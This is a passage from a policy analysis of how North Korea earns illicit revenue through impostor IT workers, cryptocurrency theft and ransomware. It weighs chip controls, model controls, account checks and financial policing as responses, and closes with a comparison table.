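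If the real Lan Duc N. had done the job from home in California, nobody would have needed a licence. eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* exempts transfers of technical data to a US person when both sides are in the United States. The law therefore treats access to the same file on the same laptop differently depending on who the worker is and where they are, which the employer had got wrong.

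Checking the identity of remote workers therefore acts as an export control at companies that hold controlled data, and at AI companies. Some North Korean hackers apply for remote jobs at defence and AI companies, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Prosecutors have not reported a case of an impostor taking a model's weights, but an impostor hired as an engineer might be able to reach files that chatbot customers cannot.

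### What the money buys

A licence rule makes forbidden goods more expensive because buyers have to pay middlemen to hide where the goods are going, and illicit revenue covers that cost. If a chain of middlemen doubles the price of a $1 million machine, the extra $1 million equals a year's revenue from about 29 laptop-farm jobs, at the $35,000 per job used in the earlier worked example.

The same North Korean networks often both raise revenue and buy goods. RAND's *North Korea’s Black Knights and Dark Networks* found that the sanctions-evading organisations and individuals it studied earn hard currency, buy fuel, luxury goods and restricted technology, and arrange finance and transport.

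The sanctions monitors describe several deals involving USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether. In 2024 a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel with it, and in 2025 a procurement agent planned to use it to buy an armoured vehicle worth nearly $1 million. The other deals were sales. The same agent offered several tons of gold for about $300 million, an official sold military radio equipment and ground radar to a customer in Laos, and the state's main arms dealer had a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million. Stablecoins suit this trade because nobody has to carry cash across a border, though Tether can freeze USDT. The monitors don't mention any purchase of AI chips.

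It is hard to trace money from a particular theft to a particular purchase, but investigators have partly done it. In March 2022, hackers stole over $600 million from the Vietnamese company behind the game Axie Infinity. Some of the money reached accounts controlled by the Cambodian representative of a North Korean weapons trader, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

Revenue can also pay for the theft of more technology. Members of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, locked the computers of American hospitals and spent the ransoms on servers, which they used to copy data from NASA, the US Air Force and defence companies in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Stolen data can also become revenue. In 2024 North Korean hackers offered files from NASA and several companies to a Russian-speaking ransomware gang.

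Some of the buying takes place inside the United States. Prosecutors allege that a Chinese man living in California used $2 million from North Korean agents to buy guns and ammunition and export them to North Korea, CBS News reported. Although the charge does not establish that the money came from IT work or stolen cryptocurrency, it shows that a few million dollars can get goods under the strictest controls out of the country.

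### What should export controls try to do?

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House panel in April that the United States should "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes". He compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the race to the Moon. On this view, a rule that slows Chinese weapons research would be worth having even if it did nothing to stop fraud such as false job applications, and even if it worked only for a time. A speaker quoted in *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing* said that export controls were no panacea but had "bought us some time".

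That is a good defence of chip controls, but it has two limits. Supporters who use it can't also count protection from North Korean fraud among the controls' benefits. And the defence doesn't extend to export controls as a whole, because Company C lost military data to a fraudster. A government that wants to keep weapons technology from its enemies has to care about false job applications too, at least at companies that hold such technology.

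The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has a different complaint, that China gets around the chip rules by renting computing power through the cloud. The obvious remedy is to control access as well as shipments. Anthropic already wants to check who its customers are before giving them its models' strongest biological abilities, and a government could require similar checks for other powerful models. The best argument for this comes from the older rules on technical data. Those rules ask who receives the knowledge and take little interest in where the computer is. If an engineer in Pyongyang can't lawfully read a missile drawing on a laptop in New Jersey, it seems odd that the same engineer could lawfully use a powerful hacking model there. (Sanctions do forbid American companies to serve North Korea, but a rule with identity checks would oblige them to look.)

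Company C is also the best argument against relying on chatbot providers to check their customers' identities. The company had government clearance and every reason to check its staff, but it still hired three impostors in about six weeks. One of the people who hosted laptops for the group was a serving member of the US military with a Secret clearance. A chatbot provider with millions of customers would check each of them far less carefully. American rules on customer checks also wouldn't cover TraderTraitor's accounts with DeepSeek, which is a Chinese company. Identity checks are more practical for AI models designed for hacking and for very large chip rentals, because these have few customers.

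The best case for focusing on finance and policing starts with RAND's recommendations, which include prosecuting more of the foreigners who help North Korea evade sanctions, sending IT workers home and breaking up particular networks, including one that sells military electronics. The case is stronger for AI, because a control that delays access does little once the tool is already widely available, whereas a trusted helper takes time to replace. When Polish authorities arrested the Ukrainian facilitator Oleksandr Didenko in 2024, at least 300 North Korean workers lost their supplier of accounts and laptop farms. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that workers soon lost jobs at two or more US companies because they could no longer reach the laptops. No chip or account control has been credited with a comparable result, though the team doesn't say how many of these workers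 lost jobs.

Policing is limited too, because it stops at the border. Members of the monitoring team have repeatedly given China the names and, in some cases, the bank details of traders who turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, but China gave no sign of having acted. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew the licence of Huione Pay, a payment company that North Korean hackers had used, but the company kept operating. Eight of the people charged in the Wang case are still at large, and the State Department has offered up to $5 million for information about their finances.

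Export enforcement and financial policing also partly overlap. A shortage of agents and analysts to track diverted technology came up at the February hearing, and some of the networks RAND wants to dismantle buy restricted technology. An investigator who follows an arms buyer's payments does both jobs. Money spent on stopping chip smuggling into China, by contrast, would do almost nothing about North Korea's illicit income from wages.

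### What each kind of measure could change

The table compares four kinds of measure across the three ways North Korea makes money online. "Model controls" means limits on publishing or selling the strongest models, and "financial measures" includes arrests of the people who move the money.

| Source of revenue | Chip controls | Model controls | Account checks and bans | Financial measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
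| Wages from IT jobs | Almost nothing; the workers need very little computing power | Could delay AI that does a week's programming unaided, but not tools for résumés and email | Could add a few per cent to costs and give investigators leads | Could make hosts and bank accounts scarcer, so that fewer jobs last and helpers take a larger share |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | Might delay downloadable hacking models by some months | Could give owners time to fix flaws in blockchain programs, but would not stop hackers deceiving staff | Could catch careless hackers and make others switch tools | Could freeze stablecoins, slow laundering and lower the price launderers pay |
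| Ransoms and sales of stolen data | Might delay better hacking tools, but would not affect an impostor who already has a login | Could make break-ins slower, with the same exception | Could expose someone who asks for help with malware, but not someone who copies files at work | Could make ransoms harder to spend, but would not recover the data |
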